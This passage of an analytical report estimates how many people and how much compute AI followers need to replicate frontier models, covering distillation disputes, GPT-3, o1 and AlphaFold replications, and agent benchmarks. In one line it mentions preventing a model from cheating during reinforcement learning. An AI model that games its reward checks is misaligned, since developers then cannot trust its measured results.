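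The study probably understates what an inexperienced follower would spend. A company that copies a new chemical usually employs chemists already, and the 34 imitated products would not include failed attempts. The 65 percent figure is therefore best read as an estimate for established competitors.

Drugs were easier to copy than most products because competitors could work out most of the method from the drug itself. Without patents, a competitor could often find out quickly and cheaply what a new drug was made of and begin producing it. An AI model's behavior reveals less about how its developers trained it, although a follower can get some of the benefit of that training through distillation.

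### How much of this carries over to AI

Much of the method in AI is code, which can be copied exactly. This removes one of the obstacles that Collins described, because copying a laser meant making new parts that differed slightly from the old ones. The laser builders also couldn't tell which features of a working laser mattered. A follower who has the code can test this by changing one line and seeing what happens, without visiting anyone. Where a developer has published its code, data and settings, a competent engineer may need very little tacit knowledge to repeat the work on similar hardware.

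The leading companies publish much less than that. Some of the missing information is what Collins calls concealed knowledge, which people withhold on purpose or have no room to print. Hugging Face's complaint that papers report only what worked is about this kind of knowledge. Teams also leave out details whose importance they don't realize. One laser laboratory paid no attention to the inductance of its transformer, and an AI team may likewise have chosen a setting years ago for reasons that nobody remembers. Experienced people also judge whether a problem is a bug or bad luck, and whether a strange result in a small test will go away at full scale. Code contains the outcome of such judgments but seldom the reasons for them.

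Hiring is the obvious way to get the rest. The researchers who left DeepSeek for other Chinese companies still remembered what had failed, regardless of what their contracts allowed them to repeat. The laser study suggests that people who have personally trained a large model are much more useful to a follower than people who have only heard how it was done. If so, gossip between companies is a poor substitute for hiring, though a follower can still use a rumor to rule out an approach.

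It is much less certain how much a new recruit speeds up a follower. A list of departures doesn't show which methods people brought with them or what the new employer already knew. Companies that hire a rival's researchers often buy more chips and expand their teams at the same time, so the effect of the hiring is hard to isolate. Sims's objection applies here too, because someone who designed DeepSeek's architecture may know little about cleaning its training data or keeping thousands of chips running. A follower that lacked all these skills would need several recruits.

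Tacit knowledge also tends to lose its value with time. Dennis gives the example of PCR, a method of copying DNA. Each laboratory at first depended on one technician with "golden hands" who could make it work, but laboratories now buy a machine. Something similar is happening in language model training. Collins proposed in 2000 that scientists should report how many attempts a result had taken, so that followers would know how long to persevere. Hugging Face's playbook does roughly this for SmolLM3. A follower a few months behind the leaders probably still needs people who have worked at a leading company, but one willing to be three years behind can get much of the same knowledge from manuals and software.

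A follower without experienced people can also learn by making mistakes, as Iran's engineers did, but how much this costs depends on the price of each mistake. Suppose, for illustration, that an experienced team completes a large training run successfully four times out of five and an inexperienced team one time out of four. If each attempt is independent, the experienced team needs 1.25 attempts on average and the inexperienced team needs four. Experience then saves $2.75 million if each run costs $1 million, and $275 million if each run costs $100 million. The true gap should be smaller, because a real team would learn from its failures and catch faults before a run had finished.

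Rethink Priorities' estimates for copying GPT-3 follow the same pattern, since the group with the larger computing budget could tolerate failed runs and use less experienced people. To that extent, a follower can replace experience with computing power if it can get the chips.

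## The view that computing power matters more than people

If chips can make up for inexperience, a shortage of chips may limit followers more than a shortage of people does. Epoch AI came close to this view in April 2026, when it argued that compute matters most in determining which companies can compete at the frontier, and that a company with a tenth of the leaders' compute probably cannot make up the difference by using what it has better. Some companies' spending differs by that much. In 2025, Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, spent more than ten times as much on compute as MiniMax and Zhipu AI (Z.ai) combined.

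The poorer company can try to invent better methods, copy the leaders' methods, or train on the outputs of the leaders' models. To catch up, it needs whatever it tries to help it more than it helps the leaders. If both sides get twice as much out of each chip, the leaders keep their tenfold advantage.

### Inventing with fewer chips

Epoch AI doubts that poorer companies can invent faster. A shortage of chips pushes researchers toward efficient methods, and DeepSeek has found several, but a rich company can test more ideas and pay researchers more. Junior researchers earn about $350,000 a year at OpenAI and Anthropic, compared with $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek.

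Some methods also look useless until someone tries them on a large model. *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (Josephson, 2025) describes tests on a language model with only 165 million parameters. The tests measured how much more compute the model would have needed to do as well without each improvement. Three improvements that help at any size together reduced the compute needed by a factor of about 3.5. The transformer, the design behind almost all current language models, reduces it by a factor of 10 to 50, but only at large scale.

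Josephson's result and Barnett's finding that developers worked out about half of the innovations in two large models on very few chips could both be true. Barnett counts innovations, while Josephson weighs them by their effect, and half of the innovations could account for a small part of the gain. Josephson's result also matters more to discoverers than to followers. A follower doesn't have to test whether the transformer works at scale, because someone else already has.

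### What copying saves

Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimated how three companies divided their spending on research and development compute. They estimated that OpenAI spent about $5 billion in 2024, of which 9.6 percent went to the final training runs of models it released. The rest paid for experiments, machine-generated training data, basic research and unreleased models. A company with a tenth of that budget could have paid for OpenAI's final runs and almost nothing else, so it could have matched OpenAI by copying alone only if it already knew how to do everything and made no mistakes.

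Among the followers, final runs accounted for 22.6 percent of MiniMax's research and development compute spending and 12.3 percent of Zhipu's. If hints let followers skip most experiments, both shares should be well above OpenAI's, but only MiniMax's is. MiniMax's share may be misleading, because about 40 percent of its final-run spending went to a single video model. Leaving out that model's family could lower the share to about 12 percent. Denain and Wu call the evidence inconclusive.

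Epoch AI concludes that copying does not remove the cost of experiments. That seems right, but copying could still save a follower a lot of money. If borrowed ideas let it cut experiments and final runs in the same proportion, the split of its spending between the two would look the same as a leader's. Excluding final runs, OpenAI spent about $4.5 billion, MiniMax $109 million and Zhipu $189 million. But the two Chinese companies were also training less ambitious models, and nobody has worked out how much of the difference comes from that and how much from copying.

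Copying also takes time. Even a company that completely understood a rival's new model on the day of its release would have to train its own. Epoch AI supposes this might take three months, during which the leaders would keep working. Ideas also flow from poorer groups to the leaders, who read academic papers, hire academics and can study any model that a poorer rival publishes.

One of Epoch AI's own examples counts against its conclusion. DeepSeek released R1 only four months after OpenAI released o1, the first reasoning model, and Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek trained R1 with about a tenth of the compute OpenAI used for o1, although the figure for o1 is speculative. Epoch AI accepts that a breakthrough as large as reasoning could let a poorer company compete, but considers such breakthroughs rare.

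The argument is mainly about a race in which a follower has to catch leaders who are still advancing. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer*, OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026. A tenth of that, $5 billion, is what OpenAI spent on all its research and development compute in 2024. A company with $5 billion might never catch OpenAI, but it could probably reproduce what OpenAI had in 2024, because it would have better chips and many of the answers would already be published.

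### How chips and skill replace each other

In 2022 Ben Cottier, who wrote Rethink Priorities' case studies of GPT-3, devised a simple formula for how much computing a team of a given skill would have to buy. The prices are out of date, but the formula still shows which costs depend on people:

Budget = K × Q × C × D / U

Q is the amount of computation in the final training run, and C is the rental price per unit of computation. D is the discount factor, which is 1 for a customer who pays the full rental price. Cottier assumes it is 0.3 for a company that owns its chips. U is utilization, the fraction of the chips' theoretical speed that the team achieves. K is the total computation for the project divided by the computation in the final run, so a team that uses as much computation on tests and failures as on the final run has a K of 2.

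For GPT-3, Q was 3.14 × 10²³ operations. Google Cloud rented out suitable chips at the time for about $0.0026 per 10¹⁵ operations, so Q × C comes to about $816,000. The final run would have cost this much at full price if the chips had run at their theoretical maximum speed and no tests had been needed. Dividing that cost by a team's budget gives the value of U/(K × D) that the team must reach.

| Compute budget | Required U/(K × D) | Values that roughly meet it | Who could do it, in Cottier's view |
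|---|---|---|---|
| $1 million | 0.82 | U = 0.5, K = 2, D = 0.3 | Only the top AI companies |
| $3 million | 0.27 | U = 0.4, K = 4, D = 0.35 | A startup with at least $10 million in capital and four engineers who had each spent a year or more training billion-parameter models |
| $10 million | 0.08 | U = 0.3, K = 5, D = 0.63 | Four people with two years of such experience between them |

Cottier thought a K of 2 required knowing almost exactly how to succeed on the first attempt. The four people in the last row were unlikely to have $10 million, so they would need to work for an AI company or find a sponsor such as a state agency.

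The project would cost about $8.6 million with the values in the last row, nearly nine times as much as with the values in the first. The first row's fewer trials account for a factor of 2.5, and its better utilization for 1.7. The remaining factor of 2.1 comes from owning the chips, which has little to do with skill. If a government lent the four people its own chips, D would fall to 0.3 and their costs to about $4 million.

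Hints can lower K by showing a team which tests to skip, and they can also lower Q. In March 2022 DeepMind published a better way to balance model size against the amount of training data. Cottier calculated that a follower who used it could match GPT-3 with a third of the computation. That would have reduced the inexperienced team's costs from $8.6 million to about $2.9 million, a bigger saving than the free chips.

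Cottier admits that the model is crude. Utilization does not rise in a straight line with experience. Talented people get cheap computing mainly because they tend to work for companies that own data centers. The formula also omits time, and the inexperienced team would probably need many more hours. Cottier was 70 percent confident in the broad conclusions, but only if the budget and talent estimates were allowed to be off by a factor of two in either direction.

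A project's K can also leave out experiments that the team benefited from. EleutherAI, an independent research collective, used only about a third of its compute on preliminary work when it trained a 20-billion-parameter model, so its K was 1.5, lower than the value Cottier expected only leading companies to reach. But EleutherAI had already trained several smaller models, and its members had spent a lot of time talking to researchers at DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. One member, Stella Biderman, also told Cottier that they had "probably got a bit lucky." Much of the testing had taken place in earlier projects or at other organizations, so the new project's K did not include it.

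The formula assumes that more computing can always make up for less skill. Economists measure how easily one input can replace another by the elasticity of substitution, the percentage by which the ratio of the two inputs changes when their relative price changes by 1 percent. When the elasticity is close to zero, output is limited by whichever input is scarcer, and more of the other adds almost nothing.

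*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) estimates the elasticity of substitution between compute and research labor at leading AI companies, and its two models give opposite results. In the first, compute and labor are strong substitutes. In the second, which allows for the growing size of experiments at the frontier, the elasticity is close to zero. If the second is closer to the truth, neither chips nor researchers can make up for a shortage of the other. The first model may describe followers better, since they presumably need fewer of the largest experiments, but neither model was designed for them.

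Companies have little financial reason to find out how few people they could manage with. Rethink Priorities estimated that compute for an average model like GPT-3 cost about 16 times as much as salaries, with a plausible range of 3 to 81. At a ratio of 16, doubling the staff would raise the total cost by about 6 percent. The estimate excludes benefits and recruiting costs, but it suggests commercial followers may employ many more people than they strictly need.

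### Distillation

In distillation, a follower trains its model on a stronger model's answers, and so benefits from computing that someone else paid for. The term originally referred only to training one model to match another's probabilities for every possible next word. Outside customers usually cannot see those probabilities, so they train on the text instead.

AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), a Reuters report based on more than 300 Chinese documents, describes an early example. In 2024, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from o1 and had another OpenAI model translate them. They used the resulting 10,750 examples in two languages to train a model made by the Chinese company Alibaba.

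The student model learns from the answers how to break a problem into steps or use a software tool. The follower doesn't have to work out what good examples look like, so it skips part of the search. It also needs fewer data workers. In *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026), Beren Millidge of the AI company Zyphra points out that American companies pay experts in mathematics, medicine and other fields to solve problems and write down their reasoning. Chinese companies could hire experts too, but asking a model is much cheaper.

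Epoch AI guesses that distillation can reduce the compute needed for a broadly capable model several-fold, though probably not tenfold. The evidence is patchy. Olmo 3, an open model, did better than the best open models of its size with a sixth as much training text, but its developers also made other improvements, so distillation contributed at most a factor of six.

Narrow skills transfer to small models more easily than broad ones. DeepSeek distilled R1 into several smaller models. The smallest, with 1.5 billion parameters, scored 84 percent on a set of mathematics problems, compared with R1's 97 percent, but only 34 percent on difficult science questions, compared with R1's 72 percent. A version with 32 billion parameters scored 62 percent on the science questions. A follower that wants broad ability therefore still has to train a fairly large model.

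The leaders can also stop offering their best models to the public, which would leave followers with older teachers. And distillation does little for the later stage of training in which a model attempts problems, a program checks the answers and training reinforces whatever worked. This is reinforcement learning, and the attempts have to come from the model itself. Generating them accounts for most of the computing cost of this stage, according to Nathan Lambert, who worked on Olmo 3, in Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*

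Reinforcement learning also takes skilled work. Millidge says that the hard parts are building varied problems, checking answers reliably and preventing the model from cheating, and that a company has to develop these abilities itself. Distillation takes skill too. Lambert reports that a teacher's outputs sometimes make the student worse, and he adds in *How distillation is used today* that the strongest model is often not the best teacher, so a follower that distills still needs researchers to find out which outputs help.

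### The accusations of 2026

In 2026, American companies and officials accused Chinese developers of distilling American models without permission. OpenAI accused DeepSeek and others in a February memo to a congressional committee, according to written testimony by Yusuf Mahmood. The same month, Anthropic said in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had held more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. In September, the NSA, the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency named six Chinese companies in a joint advisory and said they had acted "likely with Chinese government awareness," according to ABC News' *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation* (2026).

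China's foreign ministry called the accusations unfounded. Its commerce ministry said that distillation was a neutral technique that American companies also used, and threatened countermeasures if the United States acted against Chinese companies (Chen and Li, 2026, *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*, in the state newspaper Global Times). Anthropic agrees that distillation is widely used and legitimate, but objects to competitors using it on Claude through fraudulent accounts and in violation of its terms.

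How much the Chinese companies gained from distillation matters more to the question of how many people a follower needs. A US official told Reuters that Washington considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' operations disagreed, saying it was one factor alongside better engineering, algorithms, data and model design.

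Anthropic's figures suggest the answer varies by company. Anthropic attributed only about 150,000 exchanges to DeepSeek, compared with 3.4 million to Moonshot and 13 million to MiniMax. Lambert thinks DeepSeek's exchanges would have had a negligible effect on its next model. Lambert estimates that Moonshot and MiniMax together obtained 150 to 400 billion tokens, enough to meaningfully improve a model's post-training. Both companies may have obtained more than this, either from other American models or from accounts Anthropic never found.

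Everyone in this dispute has a stake in the answer. Anthropic sells a product that the Chinese companies compete with, Lambert builds open models, and Millidge says Zyphra distills too. Still, the two people who spoke to Reuters seem more likely to be right than the official, because much of the work comes after distillation. DeepSeek also showed in its R1 paper that a model could learn to reason through reinforcement learning alone, without borrowed examples, though less efficiently. A follower cut off from American models would have to spend more on chips, researchers and data workers, but it could probably continue.

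### Chips without a team

Even if compute decides which company leads, a follower may still need experienced people. The companies that Epoch AI compares all employ capable researchers, so the differences between them show only how much extra chips help a team that already has such people. In Cottier's formula, the required budget rises without limit as utilization approaches zero, and a team that cannot get thousands of chips to work together will not finish the run however many chips it has.

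Rethink Priorities found that the main obstacle for organizations that wanted a model like GPT-3 was access to compute, followed by expertise. Some organizations had only one of the two. EleutherAI tried to copy GPT-3 but built only a much smaller model. Its main contributor, Sid Black, told Cottier that the group had lacked chips more than talent.

The French government at least behaved as if it had the opposite problem. State research agencies provided more than $3 million worth of computing for BLOOM, an open model about the size of GPT-3, but Hugging Face seems to have done the most to start the project and develop the model. Cottier was 85 percent confident that no state laboratory had publicly produced a model like GPT-3 on its own by late 2022, and thought governments would find it harder than companies to attract the best researchers. But France may just have found it convenient to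 support people who were already willing to do the work. A state that had to keep its program secret could not openly sponsor a company this way. It would have to recruit its own team or direct a trusted company to work in secret.

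## How large the teams that followed have been

Records show roughly who reproduced three well-known AI capabilities: GPT-3's general language ability, the step-by-step reasoning of OpenAI's o1, and AlphaFold 2's prediction of protein shapes. The teams that directly built the followers' models were mostly small, from a handful of people to a few dozen. But most of these teams worked inside much larger organizations, and none seems to have consisted of beginners.

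### GPT-3 and its followers

Meta's OPT-175B is the best-documented case, because Meta set out to replicate GPT-3 and published an unusually full account of the work. Rethink Priorities estimated the team size and computing cost for both models.

| | GPT-3 (OpenAI, 2020) | OPT-175B (Meta, 2022) |
|---|---|---|
| Core team | 25 people | 11 people |
| Length of project | 92 days | 78 days |
| Labor, if everyone worked full-time throughout | 76 person-months | 28 person-months |
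| Computing for the final training run | $12 million | $1.7 million |
| All computing, including experiments | $49 million | $6 million |

Ben Cottier based these estimates on the contributions that each paper lists. He counted people who ran the main performance tests, but not those who worked only on fairness, toxicity or broader social effects. He gives a margin of about 50 percent either way, so OpenAI's team could have had from 13 to 38 people and Meta's from 6 to 16. Meta probably used fewer people than OpenAI, but the ranges overlap.

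The result also depends on how strictly one applies the rule for whom to count. *OPT* (Zhang, Roller and colleagues, 2022) lists 11 people under pretraining, which matches Cottier's figure. Another four ran the standard language tests, and Cottier's definition seems to cover them, which would make the team 15. The acknowledgments also thank nine non-authors for resolving infrastructure problems. Adding them would bring Meta's total to 24, almost the same as OpenAI's 25, but OpenAI's figure also leaves out helpers at Microsoft, which provided its computing cluster.

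OpenAI had published a detailed paper on GPT-3, but not its training software. Zhang and colleagues saved a lot of searching by taking most of the model's dimensions and settings from that paper and assembling their training text from existing collections.

The team still had to keep the machines running. Over two months, hardware failures forced it to restart training by hand at least 35 times and take more than 100 machines out of service. Training also became unstable, and the team had to return to earlier saved copies of the model and lower the learning rate. At one point it tried a different optimization method, saw progress stall, and changed back. Even a complete description of GPT-3 would not have prevented most of these problems.

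Meta spent about an eighth as much on computing as OpenAI, but hints probably explain little of the difference. Meta used Nvidia's A100 chips, which can be up to six times as efficient as the V100s OpenAI used and cost about the same to rent. Cottier assumed that both companies' total computing was a similar multiple of the final run, so the totals don't show how many experiments Meta skipped. Meta's own figures suggest that it needed fewer trials than Cottier thought. Zhang and colleagues estimated that experiments, smaller models and downtime roughly doubled the project's carbon footprint. If computing costs rose in proportion, the total was about $3.4 million.

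Meta published OPT-175B 23 months after OpenAI published GPT-3, but the project took 78 days, including 33 for the final training run. About four months then passed before publication, so Meta started more than a year after GPT-3 came out. The delay depended mostly on when Meta decided to do the work and when it had the chips, so it is weak evidence of how hard the work was.

DeepMind followed much faster, finishing Gopher's training in December 2020, seven months after GPT-3 appeared. The Gopher paper lists 80 authors, compared with 31 for GPT-3, and Gopher was the better model. But DeepMind had a head start. Geoffrey Irving, the paper's last author, told Cottier that the company had begun scaling up language models soon after Irving joined from OpenAI in October 2019, and that GPT-3 added "an organizational push." DeepMind was therefore partly a follower and partly an independent discoverer,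 and it had inside knowledge of OpenAI through Irving.

EleutherAI, the smallest team, was founded to replicate GPT-3 but fell short. In early 2022 it released GPT-NeoX-20B, which has about a ninth as many parameters as GPT-3 and performs worse. Sid Black told Cottier that he had done most of the work and that Stella Biderman had contributed the next largest share, less than half of his. But *GPT-NeoX-20B* (Black, Biderman and colleagues, 2022) has 17 authors and credits five people with the training infrastructure alone. CoreWeave, a cloud company, lent the chips for free because it wanted to test its new hardware. EleutherAI used roughly a third as much computation as OpenAI had for GPT-3, so its result doesn't show whether two people could have handled a full-size run.

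Hugging Face developed BLOOM, an open model as large as GPT-3, with French public computing. Stas Bekman of Hugging Face, who seems to have been its lead contributor, told Cottier that a few dozen people had worked on the model's design, but that the engineering group had "just a few people—probably three." Three engineers may therefore be enough to run the training of a model that size if they have good software, a supercomputer that someone else maintains, and a few dozen colleagues to design the model.

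No group of this kind built its model entirely alone. Rethink Priorities was 85 percent confident that every publicly known model like GPT-3 developed in the two years after GPT-3's publication came from a company that did machine learning research and had more than $10 million in capital, or from a partnership that included one.

### Reasoning models

Noam Brown, one of the researchers behind o1, told the investment firm Sequoia Capital that it took OpenAI years of research, much of which didn't work out, to find a way to train models to reason. OpenAI credits 21 "foundational contributors" and seven leaders with the reasoning research, and lists further core contributors separately.

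OpenAI disclosed the general approach behind o1 but kept the details secret. In OpenAI's talk *Learning to Reason with LLMs*, posted in October 2024, three of the foundational contributors explained that o1 develops its reasoning through reinforcement learning, breaks problems into steps, and corrects its own errors. A rival who knew this could rule out many other ways of getting a model to reason.

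DeepSeek released R1 on January 20, 2025, four months after OpenAI's first reasoning model. The method, which the company described in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), turned out to be fairly simple. The model attempts each problem 16 times, and a program checks which final answers are correct. An algorithm called GRPO then works out how much better or worse each attempt did than the group:

A = (r − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

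Here r is the reward for one attempt. If a correct answer earns one point and 4 of the 16 attempts are correct, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Each correct attempt then gets a value of 1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. Training makes the model more likely to produce attempts with positive values and less likely to produce the others. With this method, an early version of the model improved from 15.6 to 77.9 percent on AIME, an American mathematics competition for high school students.

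It doesn't take many people to find a simple method. The paper credits two researchers, Peiyi Wang and Daya Guo, with showing that rewarding correct answers is enough to make a model reason at length. Six others built the training software and kept it stable. The rest of the 18 core contributors worked on the algorithm, the data, the rewards and the testing, and the paper lists about 176 more people as ordinary contributors.

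DeepSeek put the cost of training R1 at $294,000. The two main runs took less than 12 days on 512 chips. That figure leaves out practice runs on a smaller model and, more importantly, the cost of DeepSeek-V3, the language model that R1 started from. V3 cost about $5.6 million to train, according to *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* (2025), and DeepSeek listed 148 people under research and engineering for V3. It would therefore be misleading to say that 18 people reproduced o1, because they added reasoning to a strong model that the company already had.

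*DeepSeek-R1* compares the model with the December 2024 version of o1, using scores that OpenAI had published.

| Test | R1 | o1 |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 79.8 | 79.2 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software) | 49.2 | 48.9 |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 71.5 | 75.7 |
| Aider (editing code in several languages) | 53.3 | 61.7 |
| SimpleQA (recalling facts) | 30.1 | 47.0 |

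R1 did about as well as o1 at mathematics, where a program can easily check the answers. It was furthest behind o1 at recalling facts, which a model learns mostly during pretraining. DeepSeek had reproduced o1's new capability but not everything else o1 could do.

Moonshot published its reasoning model, Kimi k1.5, in the same month. Its paper has 93 named authors, according to the reference list of *Beyond Model Scaling* (2026). Moonshot and DeepSeek published too close together for either to have learned the method from the other's paper. DeepSeek's researchers had published GRPO in early 2024, months before o1 appeared, so DeepSeek, at least, did not depend on OpenAI's remarks alone.

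Epoch AI has heard a rumor of an even faster case, in which Anthropic built a reasoning model within about two weeks of o1's announcement. Epoch AI finds the rumor believable, but there is no public record of how many people worked on the model or what they had already tried.

R1's paper and published weights then gave other teams much more useful information than OpenAI had given DeepSeek, and small open projects soon followed. *RLVE* (2025) cites one called DeepScaleR, in which, according to its title, a model with 1.5 billion parameters surpassed o1-preview, the first version of OpenAI's o1. This probably holds only for a narrow set of tests, because a model that small can be good at mathematics and poor at most other things, as DeepSeek's own smallest distilled model was. Projects like this also start with a model that somebody else has pretrained, so they show that very few people can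 do the last step of training once the method is public, but not that so few can do all of it.

### AlphaFold 2

The team that built RoseTTAFold, a system for predicting protein structures, had less information about its rival's method than any other follower. DeepMind demonstrated AlphaFold 2 at CASP14, a structure-prediction contest, but published its full method only on July 15, 2021. The RoseTTAFold team, academics from David Baker's laboratory at the University of Washington and elsewhere, published their system the same day, about seven months after the demonstration.

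According to Epoch AI, the academics knew that AlphaFold 2 went directly from a set of related protein sequences to a finished structure, and roughly what kinds of network it used. They did not know the exact architecture or how DeepMind had trained it. RoseTTAFold scored about 80 percent on a measure of how closely a predicted shape matches the real one, compared with 90 percent for AlphaFold 2. The academics trained RoseTTAFold for four weeks on 64 chips, which Epoch AI estimates was about half the computation DeepMind used.

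Epoch AI calls the academics a small team but does not give a number. They came close to AlphaFold 2 in seven months, which suggests how far experts can get with an existence proof and a rough outline. The remaining gap could be due to the missing details, the smaller amount of computation or both.

### Comparing the cases

| Leader | Follower | Delay | Leader's people | Follower's people | Hints available | Capability matched |
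|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | Gopher (DeepMind) | 7 months | 25 core, 31 authors | 80 authors | Paper; a researcher from OpenAI | Better overall |
| GPT-3 | GPT-NeoX-20B (EleutherAI) | 20 months | 25 core, 31 authors | 2 main developers, 17 authors | Paper; free software; talks with leading companies | Weaker |
| GPT-3 | OPT-175B (Meta) | 23 months | 25 core, 31 authors | 11 core, 19 authors | Paper; free software | Roughly equal on most tests |
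| GPT-3 | BLOOM (Hugging Face and partners) | About 2 years | 25 core, 31 authors | About 3 engineers, a few dozen on design | Paper; free software | Similar |
| o1 | DeepSeek-R1 | 4 months | 28 foundational contributors and leaders, plus others | 18 core, about 194 listed | Public remarks on the method | Equal in mathematics, weaker on facts and science |
| o1 | Kimi k1.5 (Moonshot) | 4 months | 28 foundational contributors and leaders, plus others | 93 authors | Public remarks on the method | A reasoning model trained in a similar way |
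| AlphaFold 2 | RoseTTAFold (academics) | 7 months | No comparable count | A small team | Outline of the design | Close, but less accurate |

GPT-3 and OPT-175B are the fairest pair to compare, because Cottier counted both core teams by the same rule and Meta was trying to replicate OpenAI's model. Meta's core team was less than half the size of OpenAI's, though still far larger than two or three people, and it used up to 63 percent less labor. In the earlier worked example, a good hint saved 41 percent when the system took a lot of work to build and 70 percent when it took little. Meta's saving falls between the two, although better tools account for part of it.

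The delays are almost no guide to team size. Gopher, the quickest follower of GPT-3, has 80 authors, while OPT-175B, one of the slowest, has 19. A company can assign more people to catch up quickly, or wait for better tools if it isn't in a hurry.

The table partly supports the view that computing power matters most. EleutherAI and the RoseTTAFold group each used less computation than the leader and fell short, while Meta trained a model of GPT-3's full size and roughly matched it. R1 is an exception if Epoch AI's speculative figure for o1 is right, because DeepSeek came close to o1 with about a tenth of the computation. Less computation may be enough when the leader has found a new method rather than just built a larger model.

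### What else could explain the small teams

A follower gets better chips and software because it comes later, whether or not it learns anything from the leader. Nvidia's free Megatron-LM software, which spreads the training of a large model over many chips, contributed to OPT-175B, GPT-NeoX-20B and BLOOM. OpenAI had no public equivalent for a model of GPT-3's size. One of the graduate students at Brown University who replicated GPT-2 said that a high school student could do it with Megatron and enough money. Black found the software very fast to run, but frustrating and slow to extend.

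These tools saved followers a lot of work that Nvidia's engineers had already done, and no follower's headcount includes those engineers. A developer in 2022 that had never heard of GPT-3 could have used the tools too, so the fall from 25 people to 11 overstates how much the hints alone helped. That fall may still be a fair guide to how many people a follower needs in practice, since followers can use the newer tools.

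The effect of experience is harder to separate from headcount, because nearly every team that followed had it. Before OPT-175B, Meta had trained a model with 13 billion parameters and another with 1.1 trillion, only some of which are used at a time. EleutherAI had trained a model with 6 billion. DeepSeek had just finished V3, and Baker's laboratory had worked on protein structures for decades before AlphaFold. A success by 11 such people shows what 11 experts can do in a company that already has working systems and colleagues they can ask.

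The record contains no good test of whether a team with plenty of computing power could follow if it had never trained a large model. The lack of such cases fits the view that following takes experienced people but doesn't prove it. Organizations with tens of millions of dollars to spend on chips usually hire experts as well, so teams with the computing power but not the experience may be rare.

Failed attempts are also missing from most of the record. Besides OPT-175B and GPT-NeoX-20B, Cottier learned of two other possible attempts to replicate GPT-3, but only by asking Connor Leahy, one of EleutherAI's founders. Neither had matched GPT-3. That makes one success in as many as four attempts, and there may have been other attempts Cottier didn't hear about. If small teams fail more often and don't report it, the published cases make small teams look more reliable than they are.

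Successes can stay hidden too. DeepMind delayed its paper on Gopher by about nine months, and until it came out, an outsider would have thought that DeepMind had no model equal to GPT-3. Cottier thought it plausible that intelligence agencies had secretly trained similar models but had no evidence that any had. Hidden successes could include very small teams, so the missing cases could bias estimates of the team size needed in either direction.

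Saying that a follower "matched" an earlier model is often generous. Without worked examples in the prompt, OPT-175B performed about as well as GPT-3 on 10 of 16 language tests and worse on three, while results on the other three were erratic or doubtful. It fell further behind when the prompt included examples. Zhang and colleagues also found that it repeated itself and handled direct instructions badly, although they thought other language models had the same faults. Followers' scores can also be misleading, because teams can choose tests that suit them and the questions can leak into their training data. DeepSeek removed about six million texts from its mathematics data to prevent such leaks, but acknowledged that its filter could not catch reworded questions. A team that only has to match a few published scores can be smaller than one that has to produce an equally useful system.

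Author lists are hardest to compare when the cases are years apart. R1's list is about six times as long as GPT-3's, even though DeepSeek was following and OpenAI was leading. Some of the difference must come from more generous crediting, but the systems have also become more complicated. GPT-3 was little more than a pretrained model, whereas R1 also needed reinforcement learning, automatic checking of answers, and people to label data.

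How many people a follower needs depends heavily on how far behind the leaders it is willing to be. The newest headcount suggests that teams trying to stay near the leaders are still growing. DeepSeek listed nearly 300 people under research and engineering for V4 in April 2026, about twice as many as for V3 sixteen months earlier. However, V4 was not an attempt to reproduce one particular system, and the true increase could be smaller because DeepSeek has changed its rules for crediting people before. Over the same years, repeating old work has come to need fewer people, and Hugging Face thinks two or three could pretrain a model like Llama 3.

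## How much hints help, and how far AI can replace the people

Nobody can say how Meta's engineers would have done without the GPT-3 paper, because no team can forget what it has read and start again. Researchers can run that kind of experiment with AI agents, which are language models that can write code, run it and act on the results. They can start the same agent on the same task many times and change only the hint. These tests also give some idea of how much of a follower's work AI can do in place of staff.

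### The speedrunning benchmark

In a public contest called the NanoGPT speedrun, programmers compete to train a small language model to a fixed standard as quickly as possible on eight H100 chips. Between June 2024 and May 2025, they cut the time from 45 minutes to less than three. Some of their ideas also work on much larger models. One of these is Muon, a new optimizer (the procedure that adjusts a model's parameters during training).

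Every record comes with its code, so Zhao, Magka and colleagues (2025), in *The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark*, could turn 19 of the improvements into tasks. An agent received the code for one record and tried to match the speed of the next. Some agents got no hint. Others got pseudocode (an outline of the new code), a description in ordinary prose, a short paper about the change, or a combination of these. The score was the share of the human speedup that the agent recovered:

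Share recovered = (old record − agent's time) / (old record − new record)

If the old record is 10 minutes and the new one is 8, an agent that gets down to 9.2 minutes has recovered 40 percent of the improvement.

Without hints, no agent recovered more than 20 percent on average. With hints, scores varied a lot between models. Each range below covers five ways of organizing the agent's search for a solution.

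| Model | Pseudocode | Description | Short paper | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini (OpenAI) | 40–43% | 16–26% | 12–25% | 24–46% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 7–20% | 6–10% | 9–20% | 24–41% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (Google) | 13–23% | 9–19% | 15–24% | 14–26% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (Anthropic) | 5–18% | 3–14% | 6–34% | 10–31% |

Good hints at least doubled the share of the speedup that o3-mini recovered, but that share stayed below half. R1 generally did worse with a single hint than with none, apparently because it attempted complicated changes and wrote faulty code. A hint's value therefore depends on whether the follower can carry it out, so a hint higher on the ladder is not always worth more. If the same is true of people, experienced engineers should get more out of a published paper than beginners do.

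The agents also started each task with a working program that people had written, an advantage that real followers often lack. When Zhao and colleagues gave o3-mini all three hints but made it build on its own earlier code, it recovered about 60 percent of the first speedup, 20 percent of the second and none of the third. It had recovered about 60 percent of the second speedup when it started from the human code.

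### Newer agents in the same contest

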